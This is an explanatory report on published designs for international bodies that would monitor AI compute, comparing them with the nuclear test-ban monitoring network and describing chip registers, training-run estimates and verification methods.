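# Published Designs for International Bodies to Monitor AI Compute and Training Runs

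## What would an international AI monitoring body watch?

An international AI monitoring body would gather data on the computers behind advanced AI systems, much as international inspectors already do for nuclear material and chemical plants. Researchers, think tanks, campaign groups and AI companies have proposed versions of one. No such body exists as of December 2026. The proposals differ on who should belong, who should report and what should happen after a breach, but most start with computing power. They would count the specialized chips that train AI models, record where those chips are, and estimate how much computation goes into each new model.

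### How large is a training run?

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, which often lasts weeks or months, chips adjust those numbers as the model works through its data. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, a term for computing power and also for the chips that supply it. These are AI chips, specialized processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers. Analysts often state amounts of compute as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

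The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in it, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, gives the usual method of calculating the total. The method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and their utilization, which is the share of top speed they reach in practice. Utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs, because chips lose time to memory bottlenecks and network delays.

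Epoch AI's own example is iGPT-L, an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 chip-days on an older Nvidia chip, the V100, with a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At 30 percent utilization:

2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The 30 percent is an assumption. At 50 percent the answer would be about 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Running 2,500 chips for a day gives the same total as running 25 chips for a hundred days, so a rule written in FLOP covers both kinds of run, provided somebody knows how long the chips ran. Runs have grown much larger since 2020. Epoch AI put the largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 60,000 times the size of iGPT-L. It also found that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year.

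A second way to estimate training compute, for the most common type of language model, is to multiply six by the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the number of passes through the data. Normally only the developer knows these quantities, but an inspector with access to both sets of records could check one total against the other. When a developer discloses little publicly, Epoch AI labels its estimate "speculative" and allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction, as it does for OpenAI's GPT-4. A body that relied on public information alone could easily be unable to tell whether a run had crossed a legal limit, which is a good reason to want developers to report.

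### Why compute, and not the models themselves?

Nobody can yet determine a model's abilities and tendencies from its inner workings reliably enough to satisfy a suspicious rival. This makes it hard to watch for dangerous models directly, which would be the more natural approach. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, starts from this problem. It gives the views of a panel of independent scientists and does not commit the United Nations. The brief identifies compute as one of the most promising things to verify, for five reasons.

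Frontier models need huge amounts of compute. Compute is detectable because it takes physical form in large clusters and buildings, and excludable because a government can withhold a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It can be quantified in operations per second, memory or connections between devices. Its supply is also concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the consent of relatively few parties.

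*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips and hardware costing billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates power draw by multiplying the 700 watts of an H100 chip by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives nearly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s draw about 138 megawatts at peak. A site that size needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and many construction workers, so a company would probably struggle to build one unnoticed, though smaller sites would be easier to hide.

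The Scientific Advisory Board also describes a possible reporting scheme in which a developer would notify its own government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the compute would verify the notice before granting access to its machines. The rule would initially cover only large runs. The scheme is based on the financial rule that banks must establish who their customers are, and it could develop into a licensing system. It seems less convincing when a developer owns its data centers, as Google does, because the same company would file and verify the notice.

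The brief acknowledges other gaps, since developers can rent data centers in countries outside the system and smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them. Chips that verify their own use would help, but experts disagree about whether they can be built. Optimists estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The board would begin with self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify.

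### How good a proxy is it?

These proposals are concerned with dangerous capabilities, such as a model that can help make a biological weapon or that its developers cannot control. They use compute as an imperfect proxy for capability. Within one family of models, more training compute predicts better test scores fairly well. Across models with different designs and data, Epoch AI finds that scores still correlate with compute but are harder to predict from it.

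Better algorithms weaken the link further, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. *Compute & Hardware*, a reference page that draws on Epoch AI's research, puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency for language models at eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. At the central estimate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about an eighth of that in two years. The reduction would be roughly threefold at the slow end of the range and nearly thirtyfold at the fast end, which makes it hard to choose a compute threshold for a treaty.

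A fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models as algorithms improve, but it also catches a growing number of ordinary training runs as hardware improves. GPT-4 was the leading model of early 2023. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 training runs of that scale every month. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would by now cover many unremarkable models.

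A monitoring body must also decide whose compute to watch. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A body that watched only those five would probably miss most of the world's AI chips. Developers use compute for research experiments and inference as well as training runs, so *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report what they use their compute for and that outside auditors check the reports.

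Chip counts are still decent evidence of who could train a frontier model, but much weaker evidence that a particular model is dangerous. A body that wanted to judge whether a model is dangerous would have to revise its threshold regularly or test the models as well.

### From a slogan to a design

Most proposals refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), or both. The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that states comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cannot punish states that break the treaty, but it refers serious cases to the UN Security Council. The OPCW verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention through regular inspections of its member states. It can also mount a challenge inspection when a breach is suspected. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024)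 describes these inspections as beginning within 12 hours of notification.

The comparison with the IAEA became common after May 2023, when OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. The statement predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI far beyond human ability. Under its proposal, an international authority could inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, as well as require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would not need licenses or audits. Tracking compute and energy use would help make this oversight practical. Companies might adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries might follow. The statement conceded that the cost of building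 such systems falls every year, which makes resources a less reliable proxy for capability.

Altman repeated the comparison in New Delhi in February 2026, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. By September, OpenAI's formal request was more modest and did not call for an inspectorate. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan for shared technical standards, which would work through national AI safety institutes and cover matters such as incident reports and the amount of research that AI does inside a company. OpenAI specified that these would not be licenses or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to give them legal force.

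Academic work had meanwhile produced a large stock of institutional ideas. Maas and Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them by function into seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilizing crises and responding to emergencies
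- conducting joint research
- distributing benefits and access

Monitoring belongs mainly to the enforcement model, for which the reviewers found especially many proposals. One critic they cite argues that IAEA-style safeguards do not suit AI systems. Others think states would never agree to such intense oversight, even if it worked technically. Two more point out how long the IAEA took to develop. It dates from 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against proliferation only with the treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. The reviewers conclude that most proposals are vague and leave out the specific attributes an institution would need.

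Given this verdict, this report uses a strict definition of a published design: a document that names an international body or network and specifies what it would collect. A бare call for "an IAEA for AI" does not qualify. The qualifying documents fall into three groups, though some barely meet the definition.

A registry is a record of chips, data centers or training runs and of who is responsible for them. The researcher Avital Balwit has briefly discussed a register of advanced AI chips that an international agency might run. A monitoring agency has its own staff and powers. The campaign group PauseAI wants an International AI Safety Agency whose approval developers would need for training runs above a certain size. A verification network spreads measurement across several countries so that members need not depend on a single inspectorate. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* outlines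 a multilateral verification body and proposes that Australia contribute to it, drawing on its experience of hosting stations for the nuclear test ban's monitoring network. The body would develop power monitoring, among other techniques, because early results suggest that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computing.

### Four questions for every design

The Scientific Advisory Board lists the data an international monitoring body would collect: the number of chips and their energy use, computing capacity and location; the data used in training; whether a system follows declared protocols; and the industry in which it operates. The body could compile a list of chips from sales and shipping records, but checking training data would require access to information that companies guard most closely.

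The duty to report could fall on chip makers, data center owners, AI developers, or governments acting for all of them. Treaties bind states, but private firms hold most of the information about AI, so a design has to specify whether those firms deal with the international body directly or only through their own regulators.

Access to the data is likely to be harder to negotiate. The board warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which basic facts such as a site's location or capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. A secretariat might keep raw declarations confidential and publish only totals, or pass everything to every member. Wide access would let members draw their own conclusions, but it would also show them where their rivals' data centers are.

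Older organizations have a mixed record of responding to anomalies, meaning signs that a declaration is false or that somebody has broken a rule. Wasil recounts that after whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear program, IAEA inspectors confirmed the violation, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and negotiations produced a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States left the deal two years later. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the chemical weapons ban, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia, which holds a veto, supported Syria.

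## How does the nuclear test-ban network collect and share data?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, but an organization in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of sensors to check for explosions, and some AI proposals borrow from that network. The network monitors the whole planet for one banned act and sends its readings to every member state, whereas the IAEA and the OPCW rely largely on visits to particular sites.

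The treaty takes effect 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. By the end of 2025, 35 of them had ratified, six had signed without ratifying, and three had not signed (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The holdouts include the United States, Russia and China (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Support elsewhere is nearly universal. The treaty has 187 signatories, and Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026 (Matangi Tonga, *Tonga ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, completing Treaty across Pacific region*, 2026).

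The organization in Vienna is called the CTBTO, but it is formally a Preparatory Commission for the body with those initials, which does not exist yet. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains that states join the commission by signing the treaty. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, so they are members, owe annual dues and have access to the data.

### From a sensor to a bulletin

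The sensors make up the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete. CTBTO had certified 293 of the stations by the end of 2025. They use four technologies:

| Type of station | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Vibrations in the ground, from explosions, earthquakes or mine blasts |
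| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean. Six stations use underwater microphones, and five use ground sensors near the shore |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound waves in the atmosphere too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at 40 of the stations, radioactive gases such as xenon |

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can show where and when something released a large amount of energy. Radionuclide stations can show that the source was nuclear if radioactive material escapes and the wind carries it to a station.

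Primary seismic stations, which detect vibrations from underground explosions, send their readings to Vienna continuously, while auxiliary stations send data only on request. The readings travel over the Global Communications Infrastructure, a mix of satellite, cellular, internet and land links that carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. The links were available 96.6 percent of the time, against a target of 99.5 percent. CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. Because the host country operates the station and might have something to hide, the system authenticates the data so that recipients can tell whether anyone has altered it.

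The readings arrive at the International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO office that processes them. CTBTO says that within minutes, software lists every signal in a station's data, along with its arrival time, amplitude, frequency and direction. The software then combines the lists from all stations to work out which signals came from the same event and where it happened.

The IDC compiles three lists of events. The first comes out after about an hour and uses primary seismic and hydroacoustic data. The software then requests more data from selected auxiliary stations. The second list, out within four hours, adds this data and infrasound readings, and the third, out within six hours, adds any data that arrived late. All three lists are compiled without human intervention, according to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. Analysts then check and correct the results and publish a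 Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days of the event, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*.

Member states have a say in these methods. In 2025, a working group of their experts approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the list that the analysts start from.

Radionuclide results take longer, because the air has to reach a station before anyone can sample it. They are also hard to interpret, because the atmosphere always contains some radioactive xenon and the amount varies widely. CTBTO has therefore been running mobile detectors in Japan to learn what a normal reading looks like.

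### North Korea, 3 September 2017

The network's response to the largest of North Korea's six declared tests shows how quickly it shares data. The explosion took place at 03:30 UTC, and 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection. Member states could see the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later, according to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017). Refined versions followed within four and six hours. The same day, Lassina Zerbo, then head of CTBTO, announced that the event had taken place in the area of North Korea's test site and promised member states a briefing before the end of the day (*CTBTO Executive Secretary Lassina Zerbo on the unusual seismic event*, 2017).

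The analysts published their bulletin on 5 September. It used data from 131 seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station, and narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometers. Further analysis raised the estimated magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1. The analysts found the event consistent with a man-made explosion.

CTBTO did not call the North Korean test nuclear. It cautioned that doing so would require detecting radioactivity in the air, and no station ever detected any from the test. Governments did not wait for that evidence. North Korea had already announced the test, and a senior UN official briefed the Security Council on 4 September, a day before the reviewed bulletin appeared.

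The network detected radioactive traces after two earlier North Korean tests. In 2006, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometers away, detected xenon two weeks after the explosion, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. After the 2013 test, detection took about 55 days. The network is therefore very good at quickly showing that a large explosion has happened, but much less dependable at proving whether it was nuclear. This weakness mattered less with North Korea, which wanted the world to know about its tests, than it would with a state that denied testing.

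### Who gets the data?

Every member can access all the data the IMS collects, including the raw readings. CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022) calls this "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data". The standard bulletins are free. Members receive the data through National Data Centres, which each government sets up to do its own analysis. A government that distrusts the IDC's conclusions can analyze the raw readings itself. It can also give the IDC its own criteria for sorting events, which the IDC will apply automatically at no charge.

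Countries cannot make much use of their right to seismic data without people who can analyze it, so CTBTO gives members free analysis software, called "NDC in a box", along with computer equipment and training. In 2025 it installed ten sets of equipment, in countries such as Jamaica, Yemen and Solomon Islands, and about 560 people attended its courses and workshops. A program that started in 2022 has helped 17 states set up a National Data Centre or revive one that had lapsed. These states still needed help a quarter of a century after the treaty opened for signature, which suggests that some members had been less able than others to use the data, despite their equal right to it.

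Universities and research institutes have more limited access. They can sign contracts to get specific data for free, and 28 such contracts were active at the end of 2025. Separately, 22 states have agreements to use the readings for tsunami warnings. These additional uses probably help keep members interested in a network that, on most days, detects nothing of military importance.

### Who decides what an event was?

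The IDC uses standard criteria to screen out events that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear, but it does not decide whether any event was a nuclear test. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who compiled 25 years of these results, found that the criteria screened out 32 percent of events. Another 35 percent were below magnitude 3.5, too small to screen, and 19 percent had too little data. The criteria could not rule out the remaining 14 percent, but that does not make them suspected nuclear tests.

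Under the treaty's Protocol, "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" belong to the member states. This applies even when a government asks IDC experts to help identify an event's source. The resulting analysis counts as that government's own, although every other member can see it.

A good argument for this arrangement is that the CTBTO needs stations inside the countries that other members are most likely to suspect, and those countries would have less reason to cooperate with an office that might publicly accuse them. The drawback is that nobody has the authority to settle a dispute.

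In February 2026, US officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. One official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the accusation. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that PS23, a primary seismic station in Kazakhstan, recorded the signals.

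Robert Floyd, CTBTO's current head, responded with two statements. In the first, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) explained that the network can detect test explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said both were far below that threshold. CTBTO had supplied the time, the location and the limits of its own equipment, but the two governments still disagreed about what the signals meant.

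### Clarification and inspection

The treaty has a procedure for such disputes, but the deadlines won't be binding until the treaty enters into force. A member that suspects another of a violation should first ask for an explanation where possible. If it asks the other state directly, that state has 48 hours to answer. It can also ask through the Executive Council, a group of 51 member states, which must pass on the question within 24 hours and the answer within 24 hours of receiving it. All members learn of both the question and the answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member can ask again and then call for a meeting of the Council.

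Any member can also request an on-site inspection without first asking for an explanation. The evidence for the request may come from the IMS, national technical means (a state's own ways of watching others from outside, such as satellites), or both. The suspected state has 72 hours to respond, and the Council must vote within 96 hours of the request. An inspection needs 30 votes in favor, so 22 Council members could block one by abstaining.

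If the Council approves an inspection, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the original request. Speed matters because aftershocks die down and radioactive gases decay. The inspectors can stay for 60 days, and the Council can grant them up to 70 more. They need separate permission to drill. The inspected state may shield secrets unrelated to the inspection, but it must then try to demonstrate its compliance another way.

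The inspectors report facts, and the Council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty. Members can then suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations. They can also penalize a state for a frivolous inspection request, for example by charging it for the preparations.

None of this was available to the United States in the Chinese case. The CTBTO can only rehearse inspections, and it had trainees and practice inspectors from 74 states in 2025. It scheduled a full field exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014.

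### Who takes part?

Only states can be members. They own and operate the stations on their territory, although CTBTO has authority over the network. Each host state is supposed to sign a facility agreement with CTBTO that sets out the details, such as maintenance, and exempts equipment from taxes and customs duties. By the end of 2025, only 50 of the 89 host states had signed one, and 42 of those agreements were in force. The missing agreements can delay repairs, because a broken station may have to wait for a part to clear customs. CTBTO sent 350 shipments to host countries that year.

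Private firms have no formal standing, so they cannot join, vote or request an inspection, and they have no right to data. The treaty mentions them only indirectly, by requiring each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and organizations, including companies) from carrying out nuclear explosions. Each state also designates a National Authority to deal with the CTBTO, so a firm with a concern would have to go through its government.

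As suppliers, firms are important to the daily running of the network. A contractor operates the communications links and has to meet the availability target, and manufacturers service the radionuclide equipment. This arrangement suits a treaty about nuclear explosions, which almost only governments carry out. It would suit AI less well, because firms hold so much of the relevant information.

### What could an AI body copy?

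A body that monitored AI could adopt some of the test ban's features without the rest, though several of them work better together.

1. Stations fixed by treaty. An annex lists every station and its host, so a government cannot quietly decline to have one. Members can move or add stations fairly easily if nobody objects within 90 days. A new type of sensor requires a formal amendment, which any one party can veto. An AI treaty would need a more flexible rule, because methods of measuring compute are still changing.

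2. Common technical standards. CTBTO certifies each station against the same specifications and checks it again after major changes. Power meters or chip counters in different countries would need similar treatment before anyone could compare their readings.

3. Continuous data flow. A primary station transmits all the time, so an interruption is itself noticeable. Readings from a data center could work in the same way, whereas an annual declaration leaves long periods that nobody sees.

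4. Equal access for all members. This is probably the hardest feature to transfer, because detailed readings from a data center could give away far more than ground vibrations do.

5. A secretariat that does not judge. An AI body could report that a site's power use did not match its declaration and leave governments to decide whether that amounted to a breach.

6. Help for national analysis centers. Without it, leaving judgment to governments would in practice mean leaving it to the few that employ enough AI specialists.

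7. Inspection as a last step. Remote data and requests for explanation could resolve many concerns before inspectors had to enter a building full of proprietary equipment. Negotiators would still have to decide how many votes an inspection needs.

8. Operation before entry into force. The signatories set up an interim organization with its own budget and the power to make agreements, and it began work in Vienna in March 1997. An AI body could likewise start measuring while ratification was still under way, though on the test ban's model its inspectors would have to wait.

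## What would an international register of AI chips record?

Unlike a nuclear explosion, an AI chip in a warehouse can't be detected from a distance, so a body that wanted to know how much compute exists and who has it would have to keep a register. Yonadav Shavit included one in a 2023 scheme for checking training runs, and most later plans for monitoring compute have some version of it. The plans are broadly similar in what the register would contain, but they include much less about who should be allowed to read it.

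### The main designs

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) sketched an early version of such a register in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of a cutting-edge AI chip to a ledger. Auditors could search the ledger for chips that were unaccounted for and work out who was liable.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed design with two linked records, as part of a plan for a "pause button" that would let governments stop very large training runs. Chipmakers and their factories (fabs) would report how many chips they make, the chips' technical specifications and their sales to a global compute supply registry. A chain-of-custody record would track each finished chip from owner to owner.

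*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that the United States and its allies track state-of-the-art chips from fabrication to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) makes whoever owns the chips or runs the data center responsible for reporting.

Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), sometimes grouped with these plans, proposes a global observatory with four registers. These would cover harmful incidents, new and expected applications, the testing and deployment history of AI systems, and the origins of data, code and models. None would record chips, so a government could learn from them that a system had failed elsewhere, but not how many chips a neighboring country owned.

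| Design | Who files | Who holds the register | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Chip producers, sellers and resellers | Not specified | Auditors; others not specified |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: supply registry | Chipmakers, fabs and suppliers | An international technical body | Policymakers and regulators |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: custody record | Registration starts at manufacture; later filers not specified | An international technical body | Regulators and suppliers receive warnings; access to full entries not specified |
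| Scher and Thiergart | Chip owners and data center operators | A central regulator | Not specified |
| Carnegie Council | Not specified | An existing neutral organization | Governments and regulators, including those unable to evaluate AI systems themselves |

All the chip register designs that specify who files reports assign the task to companies, so each government that joined would have to pass a law requiring its companies to report.

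The right-hand column is the least developed, even though giving all members equal access, as under the test ban, would show each of them where its rivals keep their chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator who collected reports on compute use would be an unusually attractive target for spies, and that even a staff member who changed jobs could take secrets to a competitor. A complete list of chips and their locations would have the same problem. Sastry and colleagues also ask how an oppressive government might misuse such tracking, and whether small users could be exempt.

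### What each entry would contain

The chip identifier is the most important field because every other field depends on it. Al Ramiah and colleagues want each chip to have a cryptographic identifier, either in the hardware or linked to the firmware, the low-level software that controls it. A plain serial number is too easy to fake. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secret digital key inside the chip, or a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint. Many AI chips can already prove their identity using a method of this kind, but it is unclear how well they would withstand a determined attacker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's methods do, and need not make it impossible.

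The maker's entry would include the chip's model and specifications, which would let anyone convert a mixed stock of chips into H100 equivalents. Without these details, a V100 from 2017 would count the same as a current processor.

Recording a chip's buyer is hard because the first buyer is often not the user. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how Nvidia's chips reach customers through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. The final owner may then rent the chips out. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore also require cloud companies to identify customers who want large amounts of compute.

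To track location, Scher and Thiergart would register data centers as well as chips, including data centers that have no AI chips yet but could install them later. One possible cutoff is a power draw of one megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s by their estimate. Each sale would require updating the register with the new owner and location. Al Ramiah and colleagues' custody record logs transfers between organizations or across borders, so moving chips between two of a company's own sites in one country would change only the location field.

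Chip retirement gets little attention, although Belfield includes destruction in the life cycle. An obvious way for an owner to cheat would be to report 5,000 chips as scrapped and ship them somewhere else, so inspectors would probably need to see the remains.

Al Ramiah and colleagues add a field for declared use. Nobody can check that one by counting chips.

### How inspectors would check the entries

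In the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, inspectors would carry out regular and surprise audits. They would compare the register with fabs' output logs, customs and shipping papers, and large users' purchase and deployment data.

The number of chips on the register should match the factory's production logs. A dishonest company could falsify both, so Sastry and colleagues also mention putting instruments on the manufacturing equipment and looking for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials. They think an existing fab is unlikely to hide part of its output, and that it would be very difficult to build a secret fab that made "ghost chips" near the state of the art.

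Avellar and Grunewald explain how the customs check could work for American export controls. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and confirms that the export license, invoice and purchase order agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The auditor then compares these with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading or air waybill that accompanies the cargo, and the warehouse's receiving log. This is cheap and does not intrude on data centers, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures.

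The remaining method is a physical count. Inspectors would take the inventory for a data center, read the serial numbers on a random sample of its chips and look for discrepancies. This can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers after the real servers had left for China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that equipment works, and note that a powered-on chip that proves its identity cryptographically is much better evidence than a sticker.

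As another check, Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data center's actual power draw with the amount its declared chips should need. An excess could mean the center has undeclared chips. The method works poorly when a building holds both old and new chips, or both AI chips and ordinary ones.

### How feasible is chip tracking?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. By its count, seven include a register of chip locations, six include chip production tracking and three include fab inspections. The only proposal it lists without a location register is the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but that plan's custody record does include location, so the count of seven should arguably be eight.

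Some published designs give an optimistic assessment of tracking new chips, mainly because so few companies can make them. Only ASML builds the lithography machines that advanced chips require, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates fabrication and packaging. Inspectors could follow each chip from the fab through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data center. If that failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

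Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which seem more likely than engineering problems to stop a register. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a chip register would take less than a year to design and set up, but they assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks.

Tracking chips after installation is more contested. In one method, a server at a known location sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite a cost of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only when chips are running and connected to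 a network, so it cannot track them in transit or storage.

Another option is to give an owner 24 to 48 hours to send in chips chosen at random from the register. If the chips have left the country, the owner will struggle to produce them in time. The American version would use embassies and consulates as collection points. An international body would need its own offices or help from its members.

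Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, judged these methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, described the results to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Here is how the two assessments compare:

| Method | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets all four CSET criteria? | A way to defeat it |
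|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Yes | Replica servers |
| Timed reply from the chip | High | Yes | Rerouted traffic or a compromised server |
| Random return request | High | No | Replicas or swapped serial numbers |
| Video inspection | Medium | No | AI-generated video |

Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about return requests, which CSET calls mail-in inspections and considers insufficiently secure. They recognize the danger of swapped serial numbers but would train staff to spot them. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. It still recommends inspections as a supplement, which makes sense because inspectors can use suspicious replies to decide where to go. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported American chips, was still a bill in late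 October 2026.

### An illustration: 15,000 missing chips

With a working register, an inspector can account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. In a hypothetical example, a country joins with 1,000,000 chips, then gains 400,000 and retires 50,000 over the next year.

Expected stock: 1,000,000 + 400,000 − 50,000 = 1,350,000 chips

Inspectors find 1,335,000, so 15,000 chips are missing, or 1.1 percent of the expected stock. Suppose that each has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100, and that somebody runs them all at 40 percent utilization for 90 days:

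15,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a tenth of the compute behind Grok 4. Whether that amount would matter depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that cap the size of a training run, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The missing chips would reach the lowest cap in about two days, the next in under three weeks and the highest in more than five years. A register therefore has to be far more accurate under a strict agreement than under a lenient one.

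Ordinary chip failures could explain some of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing center, where operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of failures. At that rate, the country in the example would lose 5,000 to 6,000 chips a year. If nobody recorded those losses, they would account for at least a third of the gap, which is another reason the retirement field matters.

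Inspectors would not have to count every chip to discover a problem. If the register still listed the missing chips as present, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips included at least one of them would be:

1 − (1 − 15,000 ÷ 1,350,000)ⁿ

A sample of 100 chips would include a missing one about two times in three, and a sample of 270 would include one about 95 percent of the time. Those are small numbers of requests for a country with over a million chips. Finding a missing chip would show that something was wrong, but not how many chips were missing or where they had gone.

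### Chips sold before the register began

The example assumes that everyone agrees on the opening figure of 1,000,000, which might be the hardest number to establish in practice. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China and about 3.4 million to other owners, some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could reduce the unexplained total to roughly a million. Epoch AI has identified which buildings house the chips in just 15 percent of cases, although it looked only for large sites.

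Scher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a register should cover existing chips as well as new ones, even though new production will soon outweigh the existing stock. In their view, the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This seems right. The 15,000 chips in the example could do the same amount of work however many others the country bought later, and better algorithms would let them achieve more with the same computation. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because China and the United States would each suspect the other of leaving chips out.

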